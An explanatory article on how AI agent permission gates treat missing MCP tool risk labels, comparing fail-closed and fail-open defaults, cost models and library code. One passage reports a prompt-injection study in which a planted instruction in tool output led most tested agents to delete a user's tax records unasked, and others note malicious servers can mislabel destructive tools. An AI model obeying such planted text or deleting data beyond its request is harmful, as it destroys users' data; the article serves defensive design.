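# Default values for missing risk labels on AI agent actions

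## How permission checks use risk labels

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act as well as write text. Given a request, the model picks an operation from an outside program, such as reading a file or deleting a record, and issues a tool call to run it. A wrong call can destroy or leak data, so agent software commonly places a check, or gate, between the model and the tool. The gate lets the call run, sends it to a person to approve or reject, or blocks it.

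Many permission checks read a risk label, a short declaration of a tool's effects such as "read-only" or "destructive". Tool developers often leave the label out, so the check needs a default for handling unlabelled calls. The same default applies to deletions and lookups, and it determines whether they stop for a person's approval.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives agents a common way to find and call tools. Its specification includes four risk labels and gives each a default value.

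### The path of one tool call

MCP divides the work between servers and hosts. A server offers tools. A host is the application that a person uses, for instance a chat program or a coding assistant; it runs the model and connects to servers. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host has the job of enforcing security policies and consent requirements, so the gate belongs there. (The host keeps a separate connector for each server, which the specification calls a client. Since the client is part of the host, rules for "clients" are rules for hosts.)

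Nuri (2025), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, sets out how one real server labels its tools. The Kubernetes MCP Server, which Nuri develops, lets an agent manage the applications on a cluster of machines. Its tool `helm_list` lists the installed applications, `helm_install` adds one and `helm_uninstall` deletes one. Suppose a user tells an agent to remove an old test application. With the messages defined in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the exchange could run like this:

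1. The host sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, a description, the arguments it takes and any labels its author attached.
2. The host passes the list to the model. The model needs the application's exact name, so it selects `helm_list`.
3. The gate finds a read-only label on `helm_list` and lets the call run. The host sends a `tools/call` message, the server does the work, and the host hands the result back to the model.
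4. The model selects `helm_uninstall`, with the name it has found. The gate finds a destructive label, and the host shows the user the pending call.
5. If the user approves, the host sends `tools/call` and the server deletes the application. If the user declines, the server never receives the call.

Refusal usually comes from a rule that somebody wrote beforehand. *Policy engine*, the documentation for Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, calls the three outcomes `allow`, `ask_user` and `deny`. An administrator could write a `deny` rule for `helm_uninstall`, and Gemini CLI would then hide the tool from the model. In an unattended run, where nobody can answer a prompt, Gemini CLI treats `ask_user` as `deny`.

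The labels arrive with the list of tools, before the model calls any of them. Each label describes a tool in general, so `helm_uninstall` has the same label whether the model is about to delete a forgotten test or the company's payroll system. An author also can't truthfully label a tool read-only if it writes when given certain arguments. Nuri recommends splitting such a tool in two.

Hosts most commonly use risk labels to choose which tool calls run without a prompt, according to a March 2026 blog post by the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project. In the overview of the MCP specification, hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool, and if every host did that for each call, no permission check would need a label. But this "must" is in lower case, and such words have formal force in the specification only when capitalised. The page on tools has a capitalised but weaker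 SHOULD, for confirmation prompts and for a human who can deny calls. MCP cannot enforce either the consent rule or this recommendation at the protocol level, so hosts can let some calls run without a prompt.

### The four hints and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls these labels tool annotations, and it calls each one a hint because nothing guarantees that it is accurate. A tool's author may set a hint to yes or no, or leave it out. (Another annotation, `title`, is only a display name.) The meanings and defaults below follow MCP's *v2026_07_28*, Python code that the project generates from the current specification. The uses come from the MCP blog post.

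| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a host can do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things; false means that it only adds | true | Show a warning before running it |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | Retry after a failure |
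| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false, because a read-only tool changes nothing. A gate therefore has to read `readOnlyHint` first. If a tool's author sets `readOnlyHint` to true on a lookup tool and omits `destructiveHint`, the latter still defaults to true, and a gate that read it alone would stop a harmless lookup as a possible deletion. The specification does not require a read-only tool to set `destructiveHint`, but Nuri's server sets it to false on `helm_list` to make the intent explicit.

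For tools that write, `destructiveHint` separates adding from deleting and overwriting. It is false for `helm_install` and true for `helm_uninstall`. The uninstall tool also has `idempotentHint` set to true, because uninstalling the same application a second time doesn't change the cluster further. Developers have to set `destructiveHint` to false for an additive tool, because a tool with only `readOnlyHint` set to false is assumed to be destructive.

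If a tool has no hints, all four default to their cautious values. A host following the specification would assume that the tool may change or destroy things, is unsafe to repeat, and is in contact with the outside world. It would assume the same about `helm_list` if that tool's labels were removed.

Unlike the other labels, `openWorldHint` also matters after the call, because output from outside may contain instructions that an attacker planted for the model to read. Where "outside" begins is a matter of judgement. Nuri counts a Kubernetes cluster as open-world, but under OpenAI's guidance for plugin developers, which Nuri cites, a private workspace does not become open-world just because another company hosts it. A tool can also be read-only without being safe. One read-only tool on Nuri's server, `configuration_view`, returns the user's cluster configuration, including the credentials.

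The current revision of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists large changes, including the removal of sessions and of the opening handshake between host and server, but no changes to the hints or their defaults. Nuri checked again in October 2026 and found the same annotations and defaults after three revisions. Developers have proposed more hints, including ones for sensitive data and untrusted output, but none had been accepted by then.

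### Missing is not the same as false

A hint can be true, false or missing. If the server's reply contains `"readOnlyHint": false`, the tool's author has declared that the tool modifies something. The host learns nothing about the tool from a missing hint, because the author may have forgotten it or never heard of it.

Some labels go missing by accident. Nuri warns that version 1 of MCP's Python library accepts the spelling `read_only_hint` without an error but sends it under a name that hosts do not recognise, so a developer may not realise that the label is missing. In an issue about GitHub's own MCP server, developers at the company reported that users were getting prompts for tools that only read. One suspected cause was that old tool names, such as `get_review`, did not inherit the labels of the properly labelled tools they pointed to.

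Software can also lose the difference between a missing hint and a false one, depending on how it stores the hint. MCP's official C# library, documented in Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, can store the hint as true, false or empty, and so can the Python code. In the Python code, the default appears only in a comment beside the empty value, so another program has to apply it. A Rust library documented in docs.rs' *Struct ToolAnnotations* stores only true or false, so it can't record that nobody set the hint.

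The official Go library always sends `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint` but can leave out `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`. An author who sets other hints but forgets `readOnlyHint` therefore declares it false. This does little harm under the specification, since `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint` both default to false.

The same mistake would be worse for `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`, because false indicates lower risk for both. Programs easily turn a missing yes-or-no value into false, so a tool with neither hint would be treated as one that only adds things and doesn't interact with anything external. Hosts do sometimes treat a missing hint as false. Nuri reports that the code editor VS Code offers a review of a tool's output only if `openWorldHint` is explicitly true.

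### Who sets the default

The specification is the first place to set a default, but the default takes effect only if a host applies it, and some hosts apply defaults more strictly than others.

The host's own code can also fill in a missing label. GitHub's issue describes how three files in the program that runs its coding agent handle `readOnlyHint`. One file keeps the hint only if it is a boolean true or false, and otherwise records it as undefined. Another changes undefined to false. A third contains the permission check, which approves a call automatically only if the value is true. A missing hint therefore leads to the same permission prompt as an explicit false, consistent with the specification. Other code can treat the two cases differently, as the agent goose does in one of its modes.

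Users and administrators can then override the host through configuration. Gemini CLI's rules have priorities, and the highest-priority rule that matches a call decides it. A rule that refers to hints matches only tools that have those hints. For example, a user might have a high-priority rule that allows any tool whose `readOnlyHint` is true, and a low-priority rule that asks about every tool from any MCP server. A labelled `helm_list` matches the high-priority rule and runs. An unlabelled `helm_list` matches only the general rule, so Gemini CLI prompts the user, or refuses the call if the run is unattended. If the user changes `ask_user` to `allow` in the general rule, every unlabelled tool runs unless another rule stops it. The general rule therefore sets the default for missing labels, even though it doesn't mention them. Adding a rule for tools whose `readOnlyHint` is false would not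 catch these tools, because a missing hint does not match false either.

Other products offer a setting for each tool. The choices in goose's *Managing Tool Permissions* are Always Allow, Ask Before and Never Allow, and a user's choice for a tool overrides the current mode. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes three similar choices, which a group's owner sets for the group's projects. A tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow. Security engineers call this "fail-open", because the action runs when information is missing. If GitLab's software persistently fails to look up the rules, the agent receives no tools. This is "fail-closed", the term for asking or refusing when information is missing.

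### Labels from untrusted servers

The hints entered MCP in the revision of 26 March 2025, whose change list includes them among the major additions (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the change, according to the MCP Blog (2026). Servers label their own tools, so a malicious server can put a read-only label on a tool that deletes files. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer went further, arguing that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

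The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's account describes the result as a compromise in which MCP would call everything a hint, require hosts to treat hints as untrusted by default, and leave each host free to rely on them more or less heavily, depending on how well it knows the server. Under the current MCP specification, hosts MUST consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. A note in the code definitions states that hosts should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers, which is closer to Hosmer's position. In practice, most hosts treat a server as trusted if the user installed it, and draw no finer distinctions.

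A default applies only where a label is missing, so it cannot protect against a false label, such as `readOnlyHint: true` on a tool that deletes files. That protection has to come from limits that do not depend on the label, such as restricted credentials or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs). A server that leaves out a label may still be trustworthy. If a host ignores all hints from an untrusted server, it treats every tool on that server as unlabelled, and its default then decides every call to them.

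There are four main ways to handle a missing label. The gate can treat the tool as dangerous, as MCP's stated defaults do. It can let the action run and rely on other limits to contain any damage. It can keep "unknown" as a separate value and infer the label from other evidence. Or the people who run hosts and tool directories can reject any tool without a label.

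## Treating unlabelled actions as dangerous

The Model Context Protocol project calls its defaults for missing labels "deliberately cautious". ChatGPT takes the same approach in developer mode, which lets users connect it to MCP servers of their choice. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT treats a tool without `readOnlyHint` as one that writes, and by default it asks the user to confirm any write. It would therefore ask for confirmation before running an unlabelled `helm_list`, although that tool only reads.

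A fail-closed default will sometimes mistakenly ask users to approve harmless calls. The argument for it is that running a harmful call without asking does far more damage and is harder to notice. The needless prompts may also push tool authors to supply the missing labels.

### Access by explicit permission

The idea comes from computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for preventing users of a shared computer from seeing or changing files without authorization. Nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws, so the principles were meant to make flaws fewer and less serious. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. A system built this way denies access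 unless its rules specifically allow it.

Part of their reasoning is that the designers of a large system will not think carefully about every object, and the default decides what happens to the ones they neglect. An unlabelled tool is one of these neglected objects.

Saltzer and Schroeder also expected people to detect a mistaken refusal quickly, while a mistaken permission "may go unnoticed in normal use". Suppose an administrator forgets to write a rule. In a system that denies access unless a rule permits it, the omission locks out a legitimate user, who complains, and the administrator fixes it. In a system that allows access unless a rule prohibits it, the omission leaves a private file open. Legitimate users can still work as usual, so the only person likely to find the gap is an intruder, who has no reason to report it. Even if the two mistakes were equally common, the mistaken permission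 would last longer.

A missing label is easier to notice when the gate fails closed. If an author forgets `readOnlyHint` on `helm_list`, a fail-closed gate shows a prompt that users can see is unnecessary. Such prompts led GitHub's developers to look for lost labels on their own server. A fail-open gate runs `helm_uninstall` without a prompt if its author forgets `destructiveHint`, and the omission may go unnoticed until an agent deletes the wrong application.

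Saltzer and Schroeder said their principles were warnings, not absolute rules. So a fail-open design isn't necessarily wrong, but its designer should be able to show that the danger is handled elsewhere or doesn't matter.

### The rule in a firewall

Firewalls, which control traffic between networks, commonly follow this principle. In *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Scarfone and Hoffman (2009) recommend that a firewall block all traffic its rules don't expressly permit, which they call "deny by default". STIG Viewer's *The firewall must deny network communications traffic by default* (2025) lists the same rule as a security requirement with a severity of "high".

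Much of the traffic that reaches a firewall carries a port number that indicates the intended service. For example, mail servers receive messages from each other on port 25, while a person's mail program submits outgoing messages on port 587. Suppose a company's administrator permits port 25 but forgets port 587. Employees working from home can't send mail, and they report the problem to the administrator that morning.

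Now suppose a colleague installs a database on the mail server for a quick test and tells nobody. The database listens on its own port. No rule permits traffic to that port, so the firewall blocks outside connections to the database. If the firewall blocked only what its rules forbade, the database would be open to the internet until somebody added a rule to block it.

Scarfone and Hoffman prefer deny by default because hosts, networks, protocols and applications keep changing, and each change can make a list of forbidden traffic outdated. An agent's tools change too. For example, the next release of a server may add a tool that nobody on the host's side has examined.

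Even firewall administrators relax the rule where it would be too inconvenient. Scarfone and Hoffman acknowledge that most organisations are less strict about outgoing traffic because their users need a wide range of applications on millions of outside machines. The principle alone doesn't determine how much inconvenience is acceptable, so the argument also needs an estimate of the rule's drawbacks.

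### The cost of an error and the cost of a question

Suppose that a gate can either run a call or ask a person first. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the call is harmful.
- L is the loss if a harmful call runs.
- c is the chance that the person, when asked, catches a harmful call and stops it.
- k is the cost of asking, mainly the person's time and the interruption.

If the gate runs the call without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the person misses a share 1 − c of the harmful calls, so the expected loss is p × L × (1 − c), plus the cost k. The difference between the two is p × L × c − k, so asking is the cheaper choice when

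p × L × c > k

and the break-even chance of harm is k ÷ (L × c).

The break-even chance can be very low. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful call costs 5,000 dollars, perhaps because a contractor has to rebuild a deleted database, and that a question costs 0.10 dollars, or about ten seconds of a person's time at 36 dollars an hour. If the person catches 70 per cent of harmful calls (c = 0.7), the break-even chance is 0.10 ÷ (0.7 × 5,000), or 1 in 35,000. At that rate, 35,000 questions cost 3,500 dollars, which is also the value of a 70 per cent chance of stopping one 5,000-dollar loss.

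If the person catches only 10 per cent of harmful calls (c = 0.1), the break-even chance is 0.10 ÷ 500, or 1 in 5,000. Asking can therefore be worthwhile even if the person misses most harmful calls, provided that more than 1 in 5,000 calls are harmful.

The argument is attractive mainly because a gate that knows almost nothing about a tool can use it. The gate doesn't need a good estimate of p, only some reason to think that p is above a very small number. If 1 in 100 unlabelled calls deletes something, and 1 in 100 of those deletes the wrong thing, p is 1 in 10,000. With a catch rate c of 0.7, a 10-cent question then prevents 35 cents of expected loss. With c = 0.1, it prevents only 5 cents and is not worth asking. The formula treats c as fixed, although it may well fall as the number of prompts rises.

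An attacker can push p far above these figures. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, had a user ask an agent to list some notes and delete one called "old draft". The list came back with a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. The agents ran on four toolkits for building agents (SDKs), none of which paused for the user's approval. One of the five low-cost models never deleted the tax records, while the other four deleted them in 479 of their 960 combined runs. Ordinary sessions contain no such trap, but a gate can't identify in advance the sessions that do.

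The loss L is also uncertain when a label is missing. If a gate overestimates L for a harmless tool, the result is one unnecessary question, which costs 10 cents on the figures above. Underestimating L can cost 5,000 dollars. The fail-closed default therefore produces many unnecessary questions in order to prevent a few expensive mistakes.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) trace this kind of reasoning in human-computer interaction to Horvitz's expected-utility models. They object that those models cover single decisions, whereas an agent's steps depend on one another, so one early error can spoil everything that follows. They built a model that places occasional checks where they should save the most time, and tested it with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Compared with a single check at the end, the extra checks cut completion time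 by 13.54 per cent, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Asking the user can therefore save more time than it takes, but the model spaced its checks out, and one participant in an earlier part of the study would rather have done the work alone than check every step.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule of the same form to tool calls. Its gate can run a call, verify it, try it in a sandbox or send it to a person, and a check is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the resources it uses. The paper tests the rule in simulated runs of 20 actions each. With a gate based only on the chance of failure, 14.75 per cent of runs included a seriously harmful action. The *CASEL* rule reduced this to 7.02 per cent with the same amount of computing. A simpler gate that ranked calls by the chance of failure times the consequence reduced it to 5.82 per cent,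 but sent 45 per cent more calls to a person.

These results support weighing p and L together. They are weaker evidence about real prompts, because Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each check works. Their simulation assumes that human approval removes 96 per cent of failures, equivalent to c = 0.96. Their gate also estimates severity partly from whether a tool can write and how sensitive its data is, and a missing label leaves a gate without some of this information.

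The calculation changes if the gate refuses the call outright. Refusing stops every harmful call, but also every harmless one. If losing a harmless call costs 5 dollars in unfinished work and L is still 5,000 dollars, refusing saves money only when more than about 1 call in 1,000 is harmful. The case for a fail-closed default is therefore weaker in an unattended run, where no one is there to answer a question.

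### An incentive to add labels

Under a fail-closed default, authors who want fewer prompts must label their tools. A tool's author usually knows whether it deletes anything and can add a label in a line or two of code, whereas the developer who picks the host's default has never seen most of the tools it will apply to. If a weather tool has no label, its users have to approve a call whenever they ask about rain, and some of them complain or move to a rival. The author can end the prompts by setting `readOnlyHint` to true. The author of a deletion tool gains nothing by leaving the label out, because the unlabelled tool gets the same prompt as one marked destructive.

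A fail-open default reverses these incentives. The unlabelled deletion tool runs without interruption, and an honest label could only add prompts. The weather tool runs freely either way, so its author has no reason to label it. Authors would have the least reason to supply the labels that a cautious user most needs.

The fail-closed version also requires little work from tool authors. The Model Context Protocol project advises them to set `readOnlyHint` to true on tools that only read, `destructiveHint` to false on tools that only add, and `openWorldHint` to false on tools with a closed domain. Each of these settings marks a tool as less risky than the default. If a tool deletes things and reaches the outside world, its author can leave all three unset, and a host that follows the specification will still treat the tool correctly.

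Economists make a similar argument about sellers who know the quality of their goods. If buyers assume the worst about any seller who doesn't disclose quality, the best seller has a reason to disclose it, then the next best, until only the worst stay silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this in laboratory experiments and found less disclosure than the theory predicts, because the people receiving the information weren't suspicious enough of silence. A programmer can avoid this problem in a gate by making it treat unlabelled actions as dangerous.

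The comparison is weaker in other respects. The theory assumes that sellers can prove what they disclose, but nobody verifies an MCP label, and a false `readOnlyHint` removes prompts just as a true one does. The incentive also depends on hosts responding to labels, and many don't. Yao and colleagues traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts and SDKs and found that 32 had no approval step. In 39 of the 41, a destructive label changed nothing, because the host either prompted anyway or ignored the label.

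A read-only label has more effect in some products than in others. VS Code skips the confirmation prompt for tools that have one. Taylor, in *Quick Fix*, added the labels after finding that ChatGPT listed read-only tools as write tools, though one case is weak evidence of how other developers respond. ChatGPT may still ask for confirmation when a tool is labelled read-only. In the OpenAI forum thread *Action Confirmation for Read only tool*, a developer asked why an app with only read-only tools still triggered confirmations. A reply explained that the label gives no automatic exemption, because a tool that only reads can still leak data to its server.

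### A question in place of a refusal

Saltzer and Schroeder's default is lack of access, and a firewall blocks traffic that no rule permits. This protection doesn't depend on anyone making a good decision at that moment. Most agent gates instead prompt a person to approve or reject the call. If the person approves a harmful call, it runs just as it would under a fail-open default, and the mistake is just as easy to miss. The classical argument that errors will be noticed therefore applies to needless prompts but not to mistaken approvals. The remaining protection depends on the person's answers, and people who see many prompts about harmless calls may stop reading them.

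Saltzer and Schroeder also held that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. A default that interrupts someone all day is hard to reconcile with that principle.

An approval can also cover more than the person had in mind. Users can let ChatGPT remember their choice for a tool for the rest of a conversation, but OpenAI recommends this only for applications they know and trust. If a user approves deleting a test application and ChatGPT remembers the choice, a later call to the same tool can delete the payroll system without new approval. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a system to check every access, and were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

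The analogy is also inexact because a firewall's administrator decides what traffic the organisation needs, while the tool's author, who writes the risk label, has no authority over the user's data. A host that runs every tool labelled read-only treats the author's description as permission. Even a strict default for missing labels is therefore a weaker safeguard than an administrator's list.

Defenders of the default can reply that a confirmation prompt still gives a person a chance to stop the action. Yao and colleagues saw this in live runs on a server they built, whose deletion tool had a destructive label and no confirmation of its own. The coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted a note without asking. Two other coding agents, Crush and OpenAI's Codex CLI, showed a dialog before any call reached the server, and cancelling it prevented the deletion. On the same kind of server, all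 180 planted deletions that models attempted through the four SDKs succeeded. A person reviewing those attempts who caught only one in ten would have stopped about 18.

Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which leaves room for human judgement about whether the access is needed. This is separate from the fail-safe default, but a prompt asking a person to approve an unlabelled tool combines the two ideas. The action stops because the label is missing, and the person decides whether it can proceed.

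Asking about an unlabelled action can even be safer than refusing it. In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci points out that denying access is safe only if it leaves things in a safe state. That was a fair assumption in 1975, when most systems existed to provide information and a user whose request failed still had whatever information was available before. It is less fair when software controls physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack cut a heating system off from the network, and its heaters rebooted repeatedly until the heating shut down. People had to disconnect the heaters by hand, and Massacci asks what would have happened if the software had refused manual access.

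A similar problem can arise when an agent controls only software. Suppose an agent replaces an application by calling `helm_uninstall` and then `helm_install`. If the gate permits the first call but refuses the second because it has no label, users are left without the application. If the gate asks a person instead of refusing, that person can approve the second call.

When no one is there to approve a call, the host has to either refuse it or let it run. Yao and colleagues report that in an unattended run, Codex CLI refused the deletion because no one could approve it, whereas Crush approves calls automatically in such runs. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a policy system for agents that offers both options for a related case, in which the agent's software asks for a decision and gets no answer. In "closed" mode, the software refuses the call, and in "open_with_alert" mode,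 it records an alert and lets the call run. The product's documentation recommends "closed" for every role whose rules the system enforces, but the default is "open_with_alert", so the system fails open unless an administrator changes the setting.

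## Why one worst-case value for everything tells the gate nothing

Choosing between "closed" and "open" decides how the gate handles unlabelled calls, but it doesn't help the gate tell them apart. If a server's author has labelled none of its tools, a default of either "dangerous" or "safe" gives the same value to `helm_list`, which is a lookup, and `helm_uninstall`, which is a deletion, so the gate handles both the same way.

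A critic of the worst-case default can accept the argument for caution, including that a wrong deletion does far more harm than a question, and still object. Hosts read risk labels to separate the calls that need a person's attention from those that don't, and a value that never varies can't separate them. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, Jonathan Hefner, one of its maintainers, raised a related doubt about a set of proposed labels. He couldn't see how a host would behave differently on receiving them. The same doubt applies to a label that has one value on every tool.

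### Direction of error and informativeness

Arguments about defaults often merge the question of which way a default errs with the question of whether it distinguishes actions that differ in risk. A worst-case default errs by stopping harmless calls, and a permissive one errs by running harmful calls. If either gives every unlabeled action the same value, the gate can't use that value to separate the risky actions from the safe ones.

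An assumed value is easy to mistake for an assessment of the tool. When a host assumes that `helm_list` is destructive, it is only applying a policy for tools it has no information about.

GitHub's developers decided to stop needless prompts on their own server by finding and adding the missing labels, which gave the agent a way to tell the previously unlabelled tools apart. In GitHub's issue, they rejected treating a missing `readOnlyHint` as true because it "would over-grant". That change would have replaced needless prompts with unapproved writes, and the agent would still have been unable to distinguish between the unlabelled tools.

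A moderate default has the same weakness, and depending on the gate's rule, it can block a harmless action or let a destructive one through. *Deep Dive* (Dumbris, 2026) describes MCPProxy, a program that sits between agents and servers and sorts tools into read, write and destructive permission classes. It puts every unlabelled tool in the write class. Dumbris presents this as following MCP's pessimistic defaults, although MCP would assume that the tool is also destructive. An agent restricted to the read class then can't use an unlabelled lookup tool. As an alternative to asking for confirmation of everything, Dumbris suggests asking only for the destructive class, but then an unlabelled deletion tool would run without a prompt.

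### Fifty calls to one server

Suppose an agent makes 50 calls to one server while tidying up a cluster. Of these, 42 only read, 7 add something, and 1 deletes an application. The host's owner is choosing between a broad rule, under which a person must approve every call that is not read-only, and a narrow rule, under which a person must approve only destructive calls.

| Labels on the server's tools | Prompts under the broad rule | Prompts under the narrow rule | Does a person see the deletion first? |
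|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| None, worst-case default | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| None, permissive default | 0 | 0 | No |

With correct labels, the broad rule prompts for the 7 additions and the deletion, while the narrow rule prompts only for the deletion. The owner can choose between them based on how much interruption users will accept.

Without labels, the owner no longer has that choice. The worst-case default produces 50 prompts under both rules, so switching to the narrow rule doesn't reduce interruptions. The permissive default produces no prompts under either rule, so the agent deletes the application without asking.

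The prompts also become less useful to the person who answers them. Every prompt is about a deletion under the narrow rule with correct labels, compared with 1 in 8 under the broad rule and 1 in 50 under the worst-case default. With the worst-case default, the person has to do the sorting that the gate would have done using the labels.

Partial labelling gives more mixed results. Suppose the author labels only the tools behind 30 of the 42 reads. With the worst-case default, these labels cut the broad rule's prompts from 50 to 20. With a permissive default they make no difference, because the gate already treats every unlabelled tool as read-only. If the author instead labels only the deletion tool, as destructive, the permissive default produces one prompt, for the deletion, while the worst-case default still produces 50.

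Once a default is filled in, the gate can't tell a missing label from an explicit label with the same value. With a worst-case default, safe labels remain distinguishable from missing ones, which is an argument for that default if tool authors mostly label their safe tools, as MCP's advice encourages. The default helps less on a server with no labels, where every tool gets the same value. This is common because servers tend to label all their tools or none.

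### Measuring the information in a label

Mutual information measures how much knowing one fact reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Here, it measures how much the label reduces uncertainty about whether a given call is the deletion.

Before reading any label, suppose the host's owner knows only that 1 call in 50 is a deletion. Information theory assigns each outcome a surprise of log₂(1 ÷ its probability). Finding that a call is the deletion has a surprise of log₂(50), or 5.64 bits. Finding that it is something else has a surprise of log₂(50 ÷ 49), or 0.029 bits, since almost every call is something else. The uncertainty is the average of the two, weighted by how often each happens:

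(1/50) × 5.64 + (49/50) × 0.029 ≈ 0.14 bits per call

Correct labels remove all of this uncertainty, so they provide about 0.14 bits of information per call. A constant default provides 0 bits, because the chance that a call is the deletion is still 1 in 50 after the gate reads "destructive". The same would be true if the constant were "safe" or "write". A programmer could delete the code that reads the label, have the gate ask about every call, and get the same behaviour.

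A label can also provide part of the information. If the tools have a correct `readOnlyHint` and nothing else, the gate can set aside the 42 reads but can't distinguish the deletion from the 7 additions. The uncertainty among those 8 calls is about 0.54 bits per call, or 0.09 averaged over all 50. The read-only label therefore provides the remaining 0.05 bits or so per call, a little over a third of the total.

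The figure of 0.14 bits is small because deletions are rare. Always guessing "not the deletion" would be right 98 per cent of the time. Bits measure how well the label separates the calls, not how much harm a mistake does, so a label that provides 0.14 bits may still prevent the loss of a database.

The measure also stays the same when every label is reversed, so informative labels can still lead the gate to the wrong decision. Suppose a bug reverses every `destructiveHint`, so that the deletion is labeled false and the other 49 calls are labeled true. These labels still carry 0.14 bits, because anyone who knew about the bug could identify the deletion. But a host that trusted the labels would ask about the 49 harmless calls and run the deletion without asking.

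Even a correct, declared label can't help a gate distinguish between tools that all have the same value. StackOne sells connectors that let agents use other firms' online services. According to *MCP Tool Annotations* (StackOne, 2026), the company sets `openWorldHint` to true on every tool, because every tool calls an outside service. A gate could use this label to separate StackOne's tools from tools that work only on local files, but not to separate one StackOne tool from another.

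The worst-case default for `openWorldHint` can make rules that cover a whole session block too many tools. The Model Context Protocol project gives the example of a rule that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data, so that an agent can't read a secret and then send it out. With correct labels, the agent could still use closed-domain tools. If no tool has a label, they all count as open-world, and the agent loses access to all of them as soon as it reads something private.

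### Filling in the default too early

Even when an author supplies labels, a host can lose that information by applying the default at the wrong moment.

A host can apply the default either when it receives the list of tools or when the gate decides on a call. A host that applies it on receipt usually writes the assumed value into the field meant for a declared one, so no part of the program can later distinguish assumed values from declared ones.

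Suppose the author of `helm_list` sets `readOnlyHint` to true and leaves out the other hints. A host that fills in defaults on receipt stores "read-only, destructive". A host that keeps the missing value stores "read-only, destructive not set". Both then apply the same rule:

1. If the tool is marked destructive, ask.
2. Otherwise, if it is marked read-only, let it run.
3. Otherwise, ask.

The host that filled in the default stops at step 1 and prompts the user about a lookup, while the host that left the value missing goes on to step 2 and runs the lookup.

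Checking for "destructive" first is a reasonable precaution when the tool's author has declared the values. An author who marks a tool both read-only and destructive has made a mistake, and a person should probably look at the call. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* documents such a rule for the coding agent Codex. But in the `helm_list` example, the host, not the author, created the contradiction by storing an assumed value as a declared one.

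A gate that checks `readOnlyHint` first, as the specification implies it should, gives the right answer under both kinds of storage. Filling in defaults early is therefore harmless as long as everyone who writes a rule checks the hints in that order.

smg-mcp's *annotations.rs* contains a real case of early filling. The library, written in the programming language Rust, connects hosts to MCP servers. Its developers explain in a comment that MCP's Rust library stores each hint as an optional value, which other code has to unpack everywhere it is used. They preferred plain true-or-false values with "conservative defaults", so their conversion function turns a missing `destructiveHint` into true and a missing `readOnlyHint` into false. After conversion, a tool whose author declared only that it was read-only is recorded as read-only and destructive.

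The library's built-in approval check handles this because it requires approval only if a tool is destructive and not read-only. But smg-mcp also lets developers add their own rules, which it evaluates before its built-in decision based on labels. A rule can check whether a tool "has" the destructive label, and a developer who used that condition to refuse destructive tools would also refuse the converted `helm_list`. The function and the condition both exist in the code, but the rule is an invented example, and there is no report of anyone running into the problem.

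A similar problem can arise without an added rule. An operator can mark a server as "sandboxed", and smg-mcp then refuses any tool on that server that reaches the outside world, before checking whether the tool is read-only. The conversion also turns a missing `openWorldHint` into true. If `helm_list` went through the conversion on a sandboxed server with only a read-only label, smg-mcp would refuse the call and give "external access" as the reason, although the tool's author had never stated whether it had any. The refusal agrees with MCP's default, but the stated reason would mislead an operator trying to find out what the tool does.

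The conversion also handles undeclared hints inconsistently. MCP groups a tool's hints in one object, which an author who declares nothing can send empty or leave out. If the object is empty, smg-mcp fills in the cautious defaults and the tool needs approval. If the object is missing, smg-mcp sets all four values to false, including "destructive", and the tool doesn't need approval.

These examples describe the conversion function and may not match how a running system behaves. In version 2.1.0, smg-mcp sets all four values to false in each new tool entry, and the code that loads a server's tools adds the entries without calling that function.

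### Defaults that servers send as declarations

A server can fill in defaults too, and then even a careful host can't tell a declared value from a default. In May 2025, the developer pottekkat (2025) fixed a bug in mcp-go, an unofficial Go library for writing MCP software. The library had been dropping any hint set to false instead of sending it. If an author declared `destructiveHint: false` on an additive tool, the server omitted the hint, and a host following the specification would assume the tool was destructive.

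A reviewer suggested always sending every hint. pottekkat objected that a hint nobody had set would then be sent as false, and argued that authors should still be able to leave a hint unspecified. They settled on storing each hint as true, false or empty.

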